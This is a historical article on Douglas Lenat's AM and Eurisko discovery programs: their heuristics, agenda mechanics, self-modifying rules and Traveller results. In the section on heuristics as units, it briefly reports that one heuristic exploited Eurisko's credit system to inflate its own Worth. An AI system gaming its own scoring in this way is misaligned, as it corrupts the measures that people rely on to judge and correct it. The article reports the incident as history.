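# Eurisko: Douglas Lenat's self-modifying discovery program and its place in the history of self-improving AI

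## The Automated Mathematician and the problem Eurisko was built to solve

Eurisko (Greek for "I discover") was a computer program that used rules of thumb to search for new concepts in fields ranging from elementary mathematics to chip design and the space-combat wargame Traveller. Douglas Lenat (1950–2023), an American computer scientist, conceived it in 1976 and ran it in the early 1980s at Stanford University and the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Its rules could act on one another as well as on the subject, so a run could produce new rules along with new concepts. Eurisko became known for designing the fleets that won two national Traveller tournaments. Writers on AI also cite it as an early example of recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements.

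Lenat built Eurisko to fix a fault in his previous program, the Automated Mathematician (AM). AM started from a few ideas about sets, arrived at prime numbers, and then produced mostly worthless results.

### A program without a target

Lenat developed AM in reaction to his disappointment with an earlier program, Beings. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that Lenat came to Stanford in 1972, after degrees in physics and mathematics, to work on programs that write other programs. Beings, his first attempt, consisted of about a hundred routines, each standing for an expert, which broadcast requests to one another. They reproduced a well-known program by Patrick Winston of MIT that learned to recognize arches and other arrangements of blocks. They could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each expert only the few facts needed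 for that task. He concluded that knowing the goal in advance had made the task too easy, and that his next program should have no predetermined goal.

The Automated Mathematician was a discovery program, which looks for new concepts and conjectures without a set target. Mathematics suited the experiment because it involves no faulty instruments, a program can generate its own data by calculation, and Lenat knew the subject well enough to write down a mathematician's working habits himself.

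He wrote them down as heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, with conditions and actions, that suggests a promising step without guaranteeing success. The conditions limit when it applies. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1981) compared two versions of one piece of advice. "Compose two operations and study the result" describes something mathematicians do, but a program that followed it would never run out of pairs to try, and Lenat called this version an "explosive." AM's version applies only if the outputs of one operation overlap heavily with the inputs of the other, both operations have high worth, and some further link connects them.

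AM was written in Lisp, in which programs are lists that other programs can edit. A mathematical definition in AM was a short piece of Lisp code. AM could run the code to see which examples satisfied the definition, and could alter the code to get a new definition.

### How AM worked

In his doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) described a program that started with 115 concepts, mostly kinds of collection (sets, lists) and operations on them (union, composition). He chose ideas that a four-year-old might have, and left out numbers and proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 named slots for its definition, examples, generalizations, worth and so on. Most slots began empty. AM also had about 243 heuristics. (The thesis gives 242 in one place and 250 in another.) Unlike the concepts, the heuristics drew on adult knowledge. AM used them to propose new concepts, fill in slots, and estimate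 how interesting a concept was.

Every task AM performed filled or checked a slot in a concept. It started with over a hundred concepts, each with about 20 blank slots, which made some 2,000 possible tasks, and every new concept added more. AM kept the plausible tasks on a ranked agenda, along with numerically rated reasons for doing each one. To rank a task, AM took the square root of the sum of the squares of its reasons' ratings and multiplied it, up to scaling, by a weighted average of the worth of the type of action (weight 0.2), the slot (0.3) and the concept (0.5). Additional independent reasons therefore raised a task's priority, but by less than if AM had simply added their ratings. AM took the top task, spent an amount of time and memory on it that depended on its priority, and went on to the next.

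The precise formula mattered little. In one experiment, Lenat made AM alternate between the best task and a random one, and discoveries took only about twice as long. But AM lost credibility with the person watching, because the sequence of steps no longer looked like research.

To find the heuristics relevant to a task, AM started from the concept involved, moved to more and more general concepts, and gathered the heuristics attached to each. A heuristic about operations in general applied to union, for example, because union is an operation. AM therefore didn't have to test all 243 heuristics at every step. A newly created concept had no heuristics of its own, so AM had to rely on those attached to the more general concepts above it.

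### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

The thesis includes a task-by-task record of one 256-task run, perhaps AM's best. In that run, a series of tasks led from sets to a famous conjecture about primes.

At task 41, AM looked for examples of equal structures by testing pairs, and almost every pair failed. One of its heuristics was to look for a looser version of any predicate that very few things satisfy. AM's Lisp definition of equality compared the first elements of two lists and then applied itself to the remainders, so dropping either comparison gave a weaker test. Dropping the comparison of remainders left a test of whether the lists had the same first element, which led to little. The version without the comparison of first elements removed items from both lists one at a time to see whether they ran out together, so it tested whether the lists had the same length.

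AM now had a strict relation, equality, and a looser one, sameness of length. Given two such relations, its Canonize operation looks for a way to convert objects so that two of them satisfy the looser relation exactly when their converted forms satisfy the strict one. At task 44, this produced a conversion that turns a collection into a bag (an unordered collection that allows repeats) containing one symbol, T, for each element. Any collection of three things became a bag of three T's. The user watching the run renamed these bags "Numbers."

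AM derived arithmetic by restricting its old operations to the new objects. Pooling a bag of two T's with a bag of three gives a bag of five, so union became addition (tasks 45 to 47). AM found multiplication at task 57. One derivation in effect replaces every element of one bag with a copy of a second bag and pools the contents. AM reached the same function by several other routes, including repeated addition, and gave multiplication a high worth because the agreement was unexpected.

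A high worth triggered further rules, including one for inverting an interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication assigns to 12 the bags (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). At task 144, AM combined this inverse with a form of union to produce the divisors of a number. It then applied a rule about extreme cases and defined the sets of numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. No number has zero divisors and only 1 has one, so AM dropped those sets. The numbers it found with three divisors were all perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. In a transcript of a different run, AM put the chance of coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the worth of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user named them "Primes."

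AM reached Goldbach's conjecture in the same way, using addition instead of multiplication. It inverted addition to get all the ways of writing a number as a sum, checked what those sums had in common, and conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It could not prove this or anything else. In the transcript, AM predicted that the conjecture would be "cute but useless," because primes were defined through divisors, which have no connection to addition. This prediction depended on one of the few rules in AM that dealt with the output of another rule. AM rated unique factorization, the theorem that each number above 1 is a product of primes in just one way, as likely to be very useful, and mathematicians would agree.

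Lenat knew he could be accused of writing the rules to fit the answers, as he had done with Beings. He excluded any heuristic that could guide AM in only one situation, and pointed out that the same rules led to both unique factorization and Goldbach's conjecture. His claim that AM received no help from the user is slightly overstated, since the record of the run shows that the user chose the names and supplied better procedures for taking square roots, factoring numbers and finding divisors. Later critics questioned whether the printed rules could account for the results at all.

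### How AM ran dry

A full run took about an hour of processor time on a PDP-10, a large shared computer of the period, and defined some 200 new concepts. When Lenat let AM run longer, the quality of its new concepts fell sharply. He measured this with a hit rate, the share of new concepts that were useful. A concept counted as a hit if mathematicians already had a name for it and AM had found a nontrivial conjecture about it, so a good idea that no human had yet named would have counted as a miss.

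Lenat reported these figures, along with two reruns in which he added a single heuristic by hand after the 200th new concept:

| Concepts generated | Useful | Poor | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 125 | 75 | 62.5% |
| Next 300 | 29 | 271 | 9.7% |
| Rerun with a rule against conjectures that join primes and addition | 29 | 260 | 10.0% |
| Rerun with a rule favoring conjectures that join a concept to the operations behind its definition | 27 | 220 | 10.9% |

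The poor concepts included numbers that are both odd and even, and "prime triples," of which there is only one (3, 5, 7).

Lenat attributed AM's decline to its having moved into number theory with heuristics written for sets. For example, AM had defined twin primes in terms of primes, primes in terms of divisors, divisors in terms of multiplication, multiplication in terms of addition, and addition in terms of the union of sets. The only heuristics attached to this chain were at the far end, and they concerned sets. AM had no equivalent of common sense about arithmetic. (Lenat's example of the missing common sense was the judgment that unique factorization matters more than Goldbach's conjecture, though, oddly, the thesis transcript shows AM making that judgment.) A trial with plane geometry supported his diagnosis. After Lenat added a few dozen geometric concepts, AM soon declined in the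 same way, and heuristics specific to geometry delayed the decline.

From the last row of the table, Lenat concluded that a few tens of new heuristics would restore the original hit rate for the next few hundred concepts. That is a long extrapolation from a gain of little more than one percentage point, which came from producing 51 fewer poor concepts and two fewer good ones. It also assumes that the benefits of separate rules add up, though Lenat observed in the same report that heuristics interact strongly and are seldom independent. His diagnosis is still plausible, but it remained unclear how much new rules would help and who would supply them.

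### Heuristics as one more field to explore

Lenat could have kept adding rules by hand, but he thought this would have to continue for as long as AM kept entering new areas. Heuristics are what he called "compiled hindsight", because one learns which moves work in number theory by doing number theory. The program doing the mathematics therefore ought to derive new heuristics from its own results. In his thesis, Lenat had already listed rules that create other rules as the leading open problem, and admitted that he had not foreseen the need for them. AM's heuristics were pieces of Lisp code written in whatever form had been convenient, often tangled together, and AM had no good way to examine them.

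In *AM article for AI Handbook*, Lenat (1979) made the proposal that became Eurisko. He hypothesized that the knowledge needed to reason about heuristics was a subset of what AM already had for reasoning about concepts. AM could look for examples of a concept, generalize it when examples were scarce, and lower its worth when it proved unproductive. If each heuristic were a record with slots, like the record for primes, the same general rules could do all this to heuristics, including themselves, without separate machinery for learning. The hypothesis also assumed that small changes to a heuristic would be as fruitful as small changes to a mathematical definition, and this proved much less true.

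Lenat had a further argument for treating heuristics as a field of study, which he called "heuretics." A discovery program needs data, and in most sciences at the time a computer could not gather any. It could propose an experiment in molecular biology but could not carry it out. Mathematics, programming and games were exceptions because they can exist entirely inside the machine. Lenat argued that the behavior of heuristics can too, because a program can record which of its own rules fired and what resulted.

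Lenat expected research by such a program to go in cycles. With a fixed set of heuristics, the rate of useful discoveries would fall until it was more useful to look for better heuristics. The program would then return to its subject with the new ones. Eventually better heuristics would also become hard to find, and the program would have to look for new ways to represent its knowledge, such as new kinds of slot. Lenat assumed that one body of heuristics could guide all three searches.

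### From AM to Eurisko, 1974 to 1984

Lenat had the idea for AM in the fall of 1974, wrote the code the following summer and completed his thesis in July 1976. According to Johnson, he was already working on Eurisko when Stanford accepted the thesis. He took a post at Carnegie Mellon University that year. In 1977 he won the Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young AI researchers, for AM. He returned to Stanford as an assistant professor in 1978.

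Eurisko needed a language that allowed changes to the kinds of slot as well as to their contents. Lenat built one, called RLL (Representation Language Language), with graduate students, chiefly Greg Harris at Carnegie Mellon and Russell Greiner at Stanford. RLL could also move records out to disk, which helped because Eurisko quickly filled the memory available to it on a DEC mainframe. Lenat's consulting work at Xerox PARC gave him access to the company's Lisp machines, including the Dolphin. These had more room for large programs, and he could leave Eurisko running on several of them for long periods.

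The first substantial results appeared in the Xerox report of April 1981, three months before the first Traveller tournament. Eurisko won that tournament and won again in 1982. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a version of the report as Lenat (1982) and a sequel on how theories form as Lenat (1983). A third paper, also in 1983, described Eurisko itself. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown of PARC published a reassessment, "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work." That year Lenat also moved to Texas to start Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

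## How Eurisko stores knowledge and chooses its next task

Eurisko kept AM's basic design of records with named slots and a ranked agenda of tasks. The main change was that the records now described the program as well as its subject. Greiner (1981) pointed out in *Overview of EURISKO* that AM had a fixed set of slots and could not examine or change the code that rated its concepts or ran its agenda. In Eurisko, heuristics and types of slot had records like those for concepts, as Lenat had proposed. Lenat called these records units.

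### The EnergyGun unit

Lenat, in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program's design and results, printed several units as they stood in the program. One of them describes the energy gun, a ship's weapon in Traveller. Lenat entered it on June 4, 1981, a month before the first tournament, as one of 146 units that he added by hand for the game. Each took about half a page. These are some of EnergyGun's slots:

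| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | The classes that energy guns belong to |
| Generalizations | Anything, Weapon | More general concepts |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | The unit with the figures for hitting a target |
| NumPresent | NEnergyGuns | The unit for the number of energy guns on a ship |
| InitialWorth, Worth | 500, 100 | How useful energy guns are on a ship, at first and now |
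| MyInitialWorth, MyWorth | 500, 400 | How useful the unit has been to Eurisko, at first and now |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | Of nine weapons examined, one was an energy gun |
| FocusTask | FocusOnEnergyGun | The task of studying this unit |
| MyCreator | DLenat | Who typed the unit in |
| MyModeOfCreation | EDIT NucMissile | Lenat made it by editing the unit for nuclear missiles |

Most of the values are the names of other units. Johnson described this as a network of boxes whose slots point to other boxes. EnergyGunAttackInfo, which Lenat entered 14 minutes after EnergyGun, lists nine numbers for hitting a target at short range and the word "Impossible" for long range. NEnergyGuns gives the permitted number of guns, from none up to one per 100 tons of ship, their power requirements, and the average number that ships had carried.

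### Worth and MyWorth

Worth and MyWorth both run from 0 to 1000, and both started at 500 for the energy gun. They fell for different reasons.

The Worth of EnergyGun measures how useful energy guns are on a ship. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armor to be invulnerable to them. After that, almost every design had that much armor, so ships with energy guns were at a serious disadvantage. As they lost, EnergyGun's Worth gradually fell to 100.

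MyWorth measures how useful the unit has been to the program. It takes account of how compact the unit is, how much processor time it has wasted, how many interesting analogies have come from it, and how many changes to it proved fruitful. Eurisko once selected EnergyGun for modification and looked for analogies between energy guns and other weapons. Little came of this, and EnergyGun's MyWorth dropped to 400. With only one score, the program could not have represented a weapon that loses battles but is a good model for inventing others.

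Eurisko also derived a heuristic from the failure of energy guns, which was that a ship should probably not carry too many of any weapon that cannot hit at all at one range. Lenat thought this was good advice, but it was based on a misdiagnosis. Energy guns have no effect at long range, but they failed mainly because of armor.

The prefix "My" marks any slot that describes the unit as a piece of data in a program. MyCreator names the person who typed in the unit, while a slot called Creator would name the inventor of the energy gun. Lenat introduced the distinction because short statements in a knowledge base are often ambiguous. He listed six possible meanings of "the size of ships is large," including that every ship is large, that there are many ships, and that the units describing ships take up a lot of memory. Eurisko had a separate place for each meaning. Besides using the prefix, Lenat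 split the single unit for a concept such as ships into separate units for the set of all ships, the typical ship, and "ships" as a type of slot. These distinctions took more memory, but they let rules look for patterns in the program's own history, such as something common to all the units one person entered.

### Inheritance

A unit does not have to store every fact that applies to it. If Lenat learned something new about weapons in general, for example that bigger ones are better, he could add it to the unit WeaponType without changing EnergyGun. EnergyGun would inherit the fact the next time a rule needed it.

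Eurisko could find such facts because it treated a slot as a function that takes the name of a unit and returns a value. Some of these functions read a stored value, and others calculate one from other slots. For example, the IsA slot of SetUnion, the unit for the union of two sets, lists three kinds of operation. The function AllIsAs starts with those three, follows their generalizations through Operation and Active (anything that can be run) to Anything, and returns the whole list. A heuristic uses IsA and AllIsAs in the same way, even though one is stored and the other is calculated. If heuristics used AllIsAs often enough, the program could start storing its value without any change to the heuristics.

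AM used the same command to check whether a concept had any known examples and to get a complete, current list of them. In Eurisko, a request for a value could specify which of these was needed and limit the time, memory and number of questions to the user for answering it. A rule that stored a value could also record how reliable it was, and a figure calculated from hasty estimates would itself count as doubtful.

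### Heuristics and types of slot as units

Lenat created the unit for the IsA slot on April 4, 1979, and it has a Worth of 600. It specifies that any unit may have an IsA slot, that Eurisko should always store the slot's value instead of recalculating it, and that the inverse of IsA is Examples. So when the program adds DefensiveWeaponType to the IsA slot of EnergyGun, it also adds EnergyGun to the Examples slot of DefensiveWeaponType. Because these instructions are stored in slots, a user or a rule can define a new type of slot by filling in a unit, without writing new code to store and retrieve it.

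Heuristics were units too. In AM a heuristic had been a block of code, but Lenat now divided its conditions and actions among many small slots. One example, H2, appears in a log of Eurisko running on March 20, 1981, which Lenat (1981) kept among his files at Stanford. (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* (White_Flame, 2023) reports that the files were behind a password until his death and came to light in November 2023.) H2's short description is "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage." It has a Worth of 700 and belongs to the classes Heuristic and Op, the class of operations. One slot contains a condition to test when a task has just finished, and others contain the message for the user, a calculation and the deletion itself. H2 looks at the units that the task created and finds out which units deserve the credit for them. It then deletes any credited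 unit whose products have never been useful and whose Worth is 175 or less.

To do this, H2 needed a record of which rule was responsible for what, so each task on the agenda named the heuristic that proposed it, under the label CreditTo. One heuristic later exploited this credit system to raise its own Worth. Other slots recorded how well a heuristic performed. For a heuristic that made conjectures, one slot counted how often its conjecture-making part had run, and another gave the fraction of those runs that ended in an error.

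In his earlier work on heuristics, Lenat had proposed further measurements, including how much harm a rule does when applied slightly outside its proper range. The program should take time to check that a rule applies unless the harm is small, in which case it can run the rule without checking. He admitted that the data needed to measure the harm precisely for a given rule were almost never available.

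The log also shows Eurisko studying its own parts. In tasks 79 to 113, it went through 35 types of slot in turn, looking for something worth doing with each, just as it had earlier with even numbers. None of the slot types led to a new task.

### Topics, tasks and rules

Eurisko ran as three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, the middle loop chose a task within the topic, and the inner loop chose heuristics to carry out the task. Each loop selected something, worked on it and then reviewed what had happened. In outline:

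```
repeat:
    choose a topic
    while the topic is worth pursuing:
        take the top task from the topic's agenda
        re-rate it, and if it drops below the next task,
            put it back and take the new top task
        collect the rules attached to the task's concept
            and to that concept's generalizations
        while time, memory and relevant rules remain:
            choose a rule
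            if its conditions hold, carry out its actions
            record the time, the memory and any new units
        review the task, and if it failed, propose tasks
            that might help and put it back on the agenda
    review the topic
```

AM had a single agenda. In the Eurisko design that Lenat described in 1983, certain units served as topics, each with its own agenda. There were eight topics at first, including Games, NumberTheory and DevicePhysics. Eurisko stayed with one topic for anything from minutes to (rarely) days of processor time. Lenat reasoned that research in a field tends to slow down until a lucky discovery opens up new things to try, so a program that abandoned a topic at the first sign of slowing would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

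To place a new task on an agenda, Eurisko started from the task's concept and moved up through its generalizations until it reached a topic. If a concept had several generalizations, Eurisko followed each of them. For example, a task about palindromes (numbers that read the same in both directions) led through Numbers to NumberTheory and through SymmetricConstructs to Aesthetics, so Eurisko put it on both topics' agendas.

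Eurisko could change its list of topics. One heuristic was to split an agenda into about three parts if it had more than four times as many tasks as the average. Another was to merge an agenda that became too short into those of more general topics. In one run, Eurisko split the Games agenda into one for Traveller fleet design and one for all other games. Days later, when it had run out of things to try in Traveller, it merged them again.

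**Choosing a task.** A task's rating depended on the reasons for doing it, some of which could be out of date by the time the task reached the top of the agenda. Eurisko therefore re-evaluated the top task's reasons before starting it. Suppose the top task was rated 700 and the next 600. If re-evaluation lowered the first task's rating to 550, Eurisko put it back in the agenda below the second, then re-evaluated the second. It repeated this until a task stayed on top after re-evaluation.

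The method avoids re-evaluating the whole agenda by assuming that a task's rating won't rise when it is re-evaluated. Lenat argued that it almost never does, because at this stage old reasons often expire and new ones seldom appear. On that assumption, the tasks further down can only fall, so none of them can belong at the top. He called this the "half-frame problem," since the ratings change in only one direction. The name refers to the frame problem in AI, which is how a program can work out what an action has and has not changed without checking everything.

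**Choosing a rule.** As in AM, Eurisko looked only at the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to the concepts above it. Lenat estimated that the number of these heuristics grew with the logarithm of the total number of rules, so a large increase in the total would add only a few. Each heuristic had a quick relevance test in its IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, to weed out obvious mismatches, and a slower, more thorough one in its IfTrulyRelevant slot.

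The heuristics also formed a hierarchy from general to specific, with methods such as trial and error at the top and rules about particular weapons or transistors at the bottom. AM had run the most specific relevant heuristic first, on the grounds that narrow advice is usually more powerful, and Lenat reported very few serious problems with this. When Lenat, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe analyzed AM's 243 heuristics, which formed a tree 12 levels deep, they found that most of the intermediate rules were no more powerful than the general rules above them. They replaced the tree with an equivalent one of fewer than 50 rules and four levels.

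Other things being equal, Eurisko also preferred rules that were more specific, ran faster, bothered the user less, had a higher Worth or had existed longer. But it could vary the whole procedure to suit the task. If time was short, it first checked the slots that specified how much time and memory a rule needed. For a vitally important task, it might ignore those slots. If there were only a few candidates, it did not rank them. If there were many, it might run one test on all of them before looking at any in detail. If the user seemed impatient, it first carried out the actions that printed messages.

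After a task, Eurisko recorded how many rules had succeeded and how much time and memory they had used, and considered whether to put the task back on the agenda. It usually put failed tasks back. If a heuristic could identify what had been missing, it proposed new tasks to supply the missing piece, with the failure listed as one of the reasons for doing them. Otherwise, the failed task waited for another turn.

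Users could make requests, but Eurisko always chose the next task. A request to define or change a concept became a task with a very high but finite rating, and a topic chosen by the user received extra weight. When Lenat selected Games to start on Traveller, Eurisko first worked on the difference between games in general and games for two players, because that task had a higher rating.

The general loop was itself a unit, and the three loops were specializations of it. This let Eurisko explain to a user what it was doing and why, and compare each step with expectations. For example, a rule was supposed to take about a minute, and a quick test of relevance was supposed to take less time than the thorough one. New rules written by other heuristics often violated the second expectation, and Eurisko could detect and correct this. Unusually long running times were a warning sign of an infinite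 loop. Lenat had originally made the loop a unit so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but every attempt produced bugs.

The version of Eurisko that ran in March 1981 may have been simpler than this. Greiner's draft from early 1981 describes several agendas, but the code in the log adds tasks to a single agenda.

### One task from start to finish

The March 20 log begins with a short example of the middle and inner loops. Task 1 was to focus on PerfSquare, the unit for perfect squares. PerfSquare's Examples slot was empty, so heuristic H7 proposed looking for examples. The new task consisted of a rating (825), the unit (PerfSquare), the slot (Examples), a reason (studying a concept requires data about its instances) and the credit to H7.

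Eurisko took this up as task 2 but could not complete it. Perfect squares are the results of squaring numbers, and the unit for the operation Square had no record of being applied to anything. Another heuristic, H10, proposed filling that gap, with the stalled task as its reason. This became task 3, with a rating of 824, and Eurisko squared 200 numbers and stored the results. It then returned to the original task as task 4, which now had a rating of 412 and a second reason, that it had been waiting for data about Square. This time Eurisko found 200 examples of perfect squares.

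The stalled task went back on the agenda at half its original rating, and the task meant to help it was rated one point below that original rating, so the helper was certain to run first. The same thing happened later in the run, when a task rated 625 stalled, its helper ran at 624, and the stalled task returned at 312. Lenat's 1983 description adds that a helper's success should raise the priority of the task it was meant to help, but no such increase is visible here, since PerfSquare came back at exactly half its old rating.

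The next search, for prime numbers, needed no helper and found 78. (There are 78 primes below 400, and Eurisko also found 200 even and 200 odd numbers, so it had probably tested the first 400 whole numbers.)

Lenat's general account of discovery began with a search for examples. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat 1983) describes a cycle that starts by gathering data about anything new, then looks for regularities in the data, forms and tests hypotheses, and makes new definitions that shorten the most useful hypotheses. Eurisko's work on Traveller began the same way. One of the units Lenat had added, PlayTravellerFleetBattle, represented the activity of playing the game. It had no examples, so a general heuristic proposed finding some. To produce one, Eurisko had to design two fleets and simulate a battle between them.

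A second log, which Lenat (1981) saved four days after the first, shows a weakness in the ratings. The run started with the same tasks, but the reason for collecting data about Square appeared twice in identical words, and the rating was 924 instead of 824. The resumed search for perfect squares also had a duplicate reason and a rating of 512 instead of 412. The program apparently counted a repeated reason as additional support. Later in the run, it recorded the same conjecture about the heuristic H5 six times, and the task of specializing H5 reached the maximum rating of 1000, based on 16 reasons.

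### Rules about rules

Many AI programs of the period distinguished rules about their subject from metarules, which are rules about other rules. Lenat decided against making this distinction in Eurisko. He thought a distinction should exist only if it led to some practical advantage. Heuristics examine and modify concepts, and since Eurisko's heuristics were themselves concepts, the same heuristic could work on both the subject's concepts and other heuristics.

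The heuristic H1, for example, applies to any operation whose results are sometimes very good but mostly poor, and it recommends looking for more specialized versions of the operation. Its code in the log of March 24 checks that at least one result has a high Worth and that fewer than a fifth of them do. This test isn't specific to mathematics or to rules, and a heuristic is a kind of operation with a record of its results, so H1 applied to itself when Eurisko focused on it. More than four-fifths of H1's results had been poor, and it proposed a task to find specializations of H1.

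In the code, H1 also set the priority of such a task to the average of its own Worth and the Worth of the unit to be specialized. A heuristic's Worth therefore affected how soon Eurisko acted on its suggestions.

Eurisko eventually introduced the distinction that Lenat had rejected, by defining the set of heuristics that could operate on other heuristics. It did so mainly because its rules for judging concepts rated the definition as elegant. It then kept the set because these heuristics usually took much longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat put the difference at about a factor of ten and agreed that in hindsight it was to be expected. The program tests a new number concept by looking for examples of it, but to test a new rule it may have to create a dozen concepts with the rule and test each of them. The new category did not restrict the heuristics, each of which could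 still run on both rules and ordinary concepts.

In principle, Eurisko could revise its own rules and slots with the same methods it applied to perfect squares. In early 1981, however, the user still made almost all the significant changes, according to Greiner.

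## How Eurisko changes its own heuristics, vocabulary and code

In 1976 Lenat tried to produce new heuristics by applying AM's heuristics to one another, an obvious approach because they had done well on mathematical concepts. "Time after time," he wrote in 1983, "the results were terrible." He didn't consider the eventual remedy, changing how the program represented its heuristics, until 1979.

### Why mutation worked on mathematics and failed on rules

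AM produced many of its concepts by mutation, a small mechanical change to an existing definition. Its definition of SetOfSets, a set whose elements are all sets, was one short Lisp function:

```
(LAMBDA (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
                 (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The function takes an object s and returns true if s satisfies the definition of a set and so does every element of s. To generalize SetOfSets, AM could put List in place of Set:

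```
(LAMBDA (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn List) s)
                 (EVERY s (Defn List))))
```

AM represented a set as a list without repeated elements. Every set of sets therefore passed the new test, and so did lists of lists that contained repeats. AM did not check in advance whether the new function meant anything. It treated the function as the definition of some concept more general than SetOfSets, set up a record for that concept, and might later look for examples.

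Changes like this often produced sensible concepts because Lisp has close ties to mathematics. Lenat came to think that AM had been searching through short Lisp functions, and that common mathematical ideas happen to be short when written in Lisp. If useful ideas are short expressions, a program that makes small changes without understanding them will still find useful ideas fairly often. Lenat admitted that this made AM's success look more like a fluke.

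This gave Lenat a second explanation for AM's decline, which he had earlier attributed to a lack of heuristics for number theory. AM's first definitions were a couple of lines long, but the ones it built from them grew to half a page, and small changes to code that long seldom produced anything useful. Both explanations can be true, since better heuristics would guide the changes and shorter definitions would need less guidance. But Lenat now put representation first, because he thought even good heuristics might not be enough if the code came in pieces of the wrong size for the operations that changed it.

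The mismatch was worse for heuristics. Each was nominally a record, but its IF and THEN slots each held a large block of Lisp, often over a page long. Lenat had estimated in 1981 that a typical AM heuristic had about 20 blanks to fill, with about 100 possible entries for each. That allows 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, grammatical heuristics for elementary mathematics alone. Most would never fire, and almost all the others would do something irrelevant. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conceded that learning new heuristics had proved much harder than anyone first expected.

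### Splitting IF and THEN into small slots

Lenat divided the blocks into small pieces and made a type of slot for each kind of piece. He found the kinds by looking through the IF and THEN code for things that many heuristics did. For example, many printed a message just before they finished, so he defined a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the print commands into it, and shortened them by leaving out the details they had in common. He did the same for other kinds of test and action until no IF or THEN slot remained. Over about six years, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3.

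In 1981 Lenat printed a heuristic called Generalize-Rare-Predicate in the new form. It is the rule that led AM from equality to sameness of length, and so to numbers. These are some of its slots, in paraphrase:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| If just finished a task | The task dealt with a predicate P |
| If truly relevant | P returns true less than 5% as often as the average predicate |
| If resources available | There are at least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells to spare |
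| Then add task to agenda | Look for generalizations of P |
| Then conjecture | P is less interesting than expected, and its generalizations may be better |
| Then modify slots | Lower the Worth of P by 10% and of its specializations by 50%, and raise the Worth of its generalizations by 20% |
| Good examples | Generalizing equality of sets to sameness of length |
| Bad examples | Generalizing equality of sets to sameness of first element |

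The type of slot determines roughly what its contents look like. An entry in ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, is always a series of calls that create units and fill them in, and it should take about ten seconds per unit to run. A mutation can change a threshold or swap an entry for another of the same type and still produce a rule that makes some sense.

Heuristics written in the old form continued to run. Eurisko could assemble complete IF and THEN parts from the small slots when needed, and it updated the assembled version if one of those slots changed.

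Lenat reported that mutation now produced a high percentage of good heuristics again. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) credits him with discovering that such programs need representations whose form closely matches their meaning. But Lenat gave no figure for the improvement, and his counts from 1981 (below) are much lower than his description suggests. The remedy was also largely Lenat's work rather than Eurisko's. Eurisko later proposed new slots by the same method, but it started from a vocabulary that he had spent years adjusting.

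### Changing heuristics

One of Eurisko's general heuristics was to try generalizing any operation with a long record of success. The heuristic H12 had such a record, so Eurisko added an agenda task to generalize it.

According to Lenat, several heuristics applied when Eurisko got to this task. One of them found that H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot joined its tests with AND, and created a copy of H12, called H12′, that joined them with OR, so that only one test had to succeed instead of all of them.

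H12′ passed this quick relevance check much more often than H12 did, but it didn't pass the slower, thorough check that followed any more often. The quick check didn't become noticeably faster either, so the mutation had only sent more hopeless cases on to the thorough check.

Eurisko detected this and deleted H12′. It then wrote a few new heuristics, each of which would have prevented H12′ from surviving if it had existed earlier. They included:

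- never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic
- never generalize the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic
- never change the main connective in a slot

One failure is not enough to tell which of these lessons is right. Eurisko treated most of them as probably wrong or too extreme, so it gave each only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how each performed. The rule about AND and OR eventually became permanent, along with a variant of the rule about IfPotentiallyRelevant.

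Two years earlier, Lenat had told a similar story with different details. In it, the mutated heuristic was much like H1 and suggested specializing anything that was only occasionally useful. Its quick check required that the task be to specialize something and that Eurisko had not yet chosen which slot to change. Eurisko replaced AND with TheFirstOf, which dropped the second condition, so the heuristic kept firing after the choice had been made and produced a continuous stream of new tasks and concepts. Another heuristic detected the sudden influx of uninvestigated concepts and deleted the mutant. The lesson that remained was not to replace AND with any other predicate when modifying an If part, which was broader than the lesson from H12.

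These may be two incidents or two versions of the same one. In both, the mutation failed, and Eurisko gained only advice about which mutations to avoid.

Lenat also measured how much such advice helped. He had Eurisko apply the specializing heuristic to itself, which took 500 tasks and 34 minutes of processor time on a DEC mainframe. Then he started again from scratch, but kept the four new heuristics with the highest Worth. One was the rule against replacing AND. Two others restricted specialization to slots with a high Worth, or to slots that define a concept instead of commenting on it. (Before this, Eurisko could "specialize" a heuristic by altering its English description.) The fourth deleted a new concept if its defining slots matched those of an existing one. The second run took 75 tasks and 9 minutes. These were the specializations that each run produced:

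| Type of specialization | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialized and potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
| Looked more specialized but was equivalent to the original | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often and did the same thing | 180 | 9 |
| Too specialized ever to fire | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |

The share of potentially useful heuristics rose from 0.7% to 5%, entirely because Eurisko produced fewer useless ones. The four learned rules did little to reduce the harmful ones, so Lenat had to write four more by hand to eliminate those. The test was also easy, because Lenat tested the learned rules on the same task Eurisko had learned them from. The rules did save time and memory on that task, but we can't tell from this test how well they would have worked on a different one.

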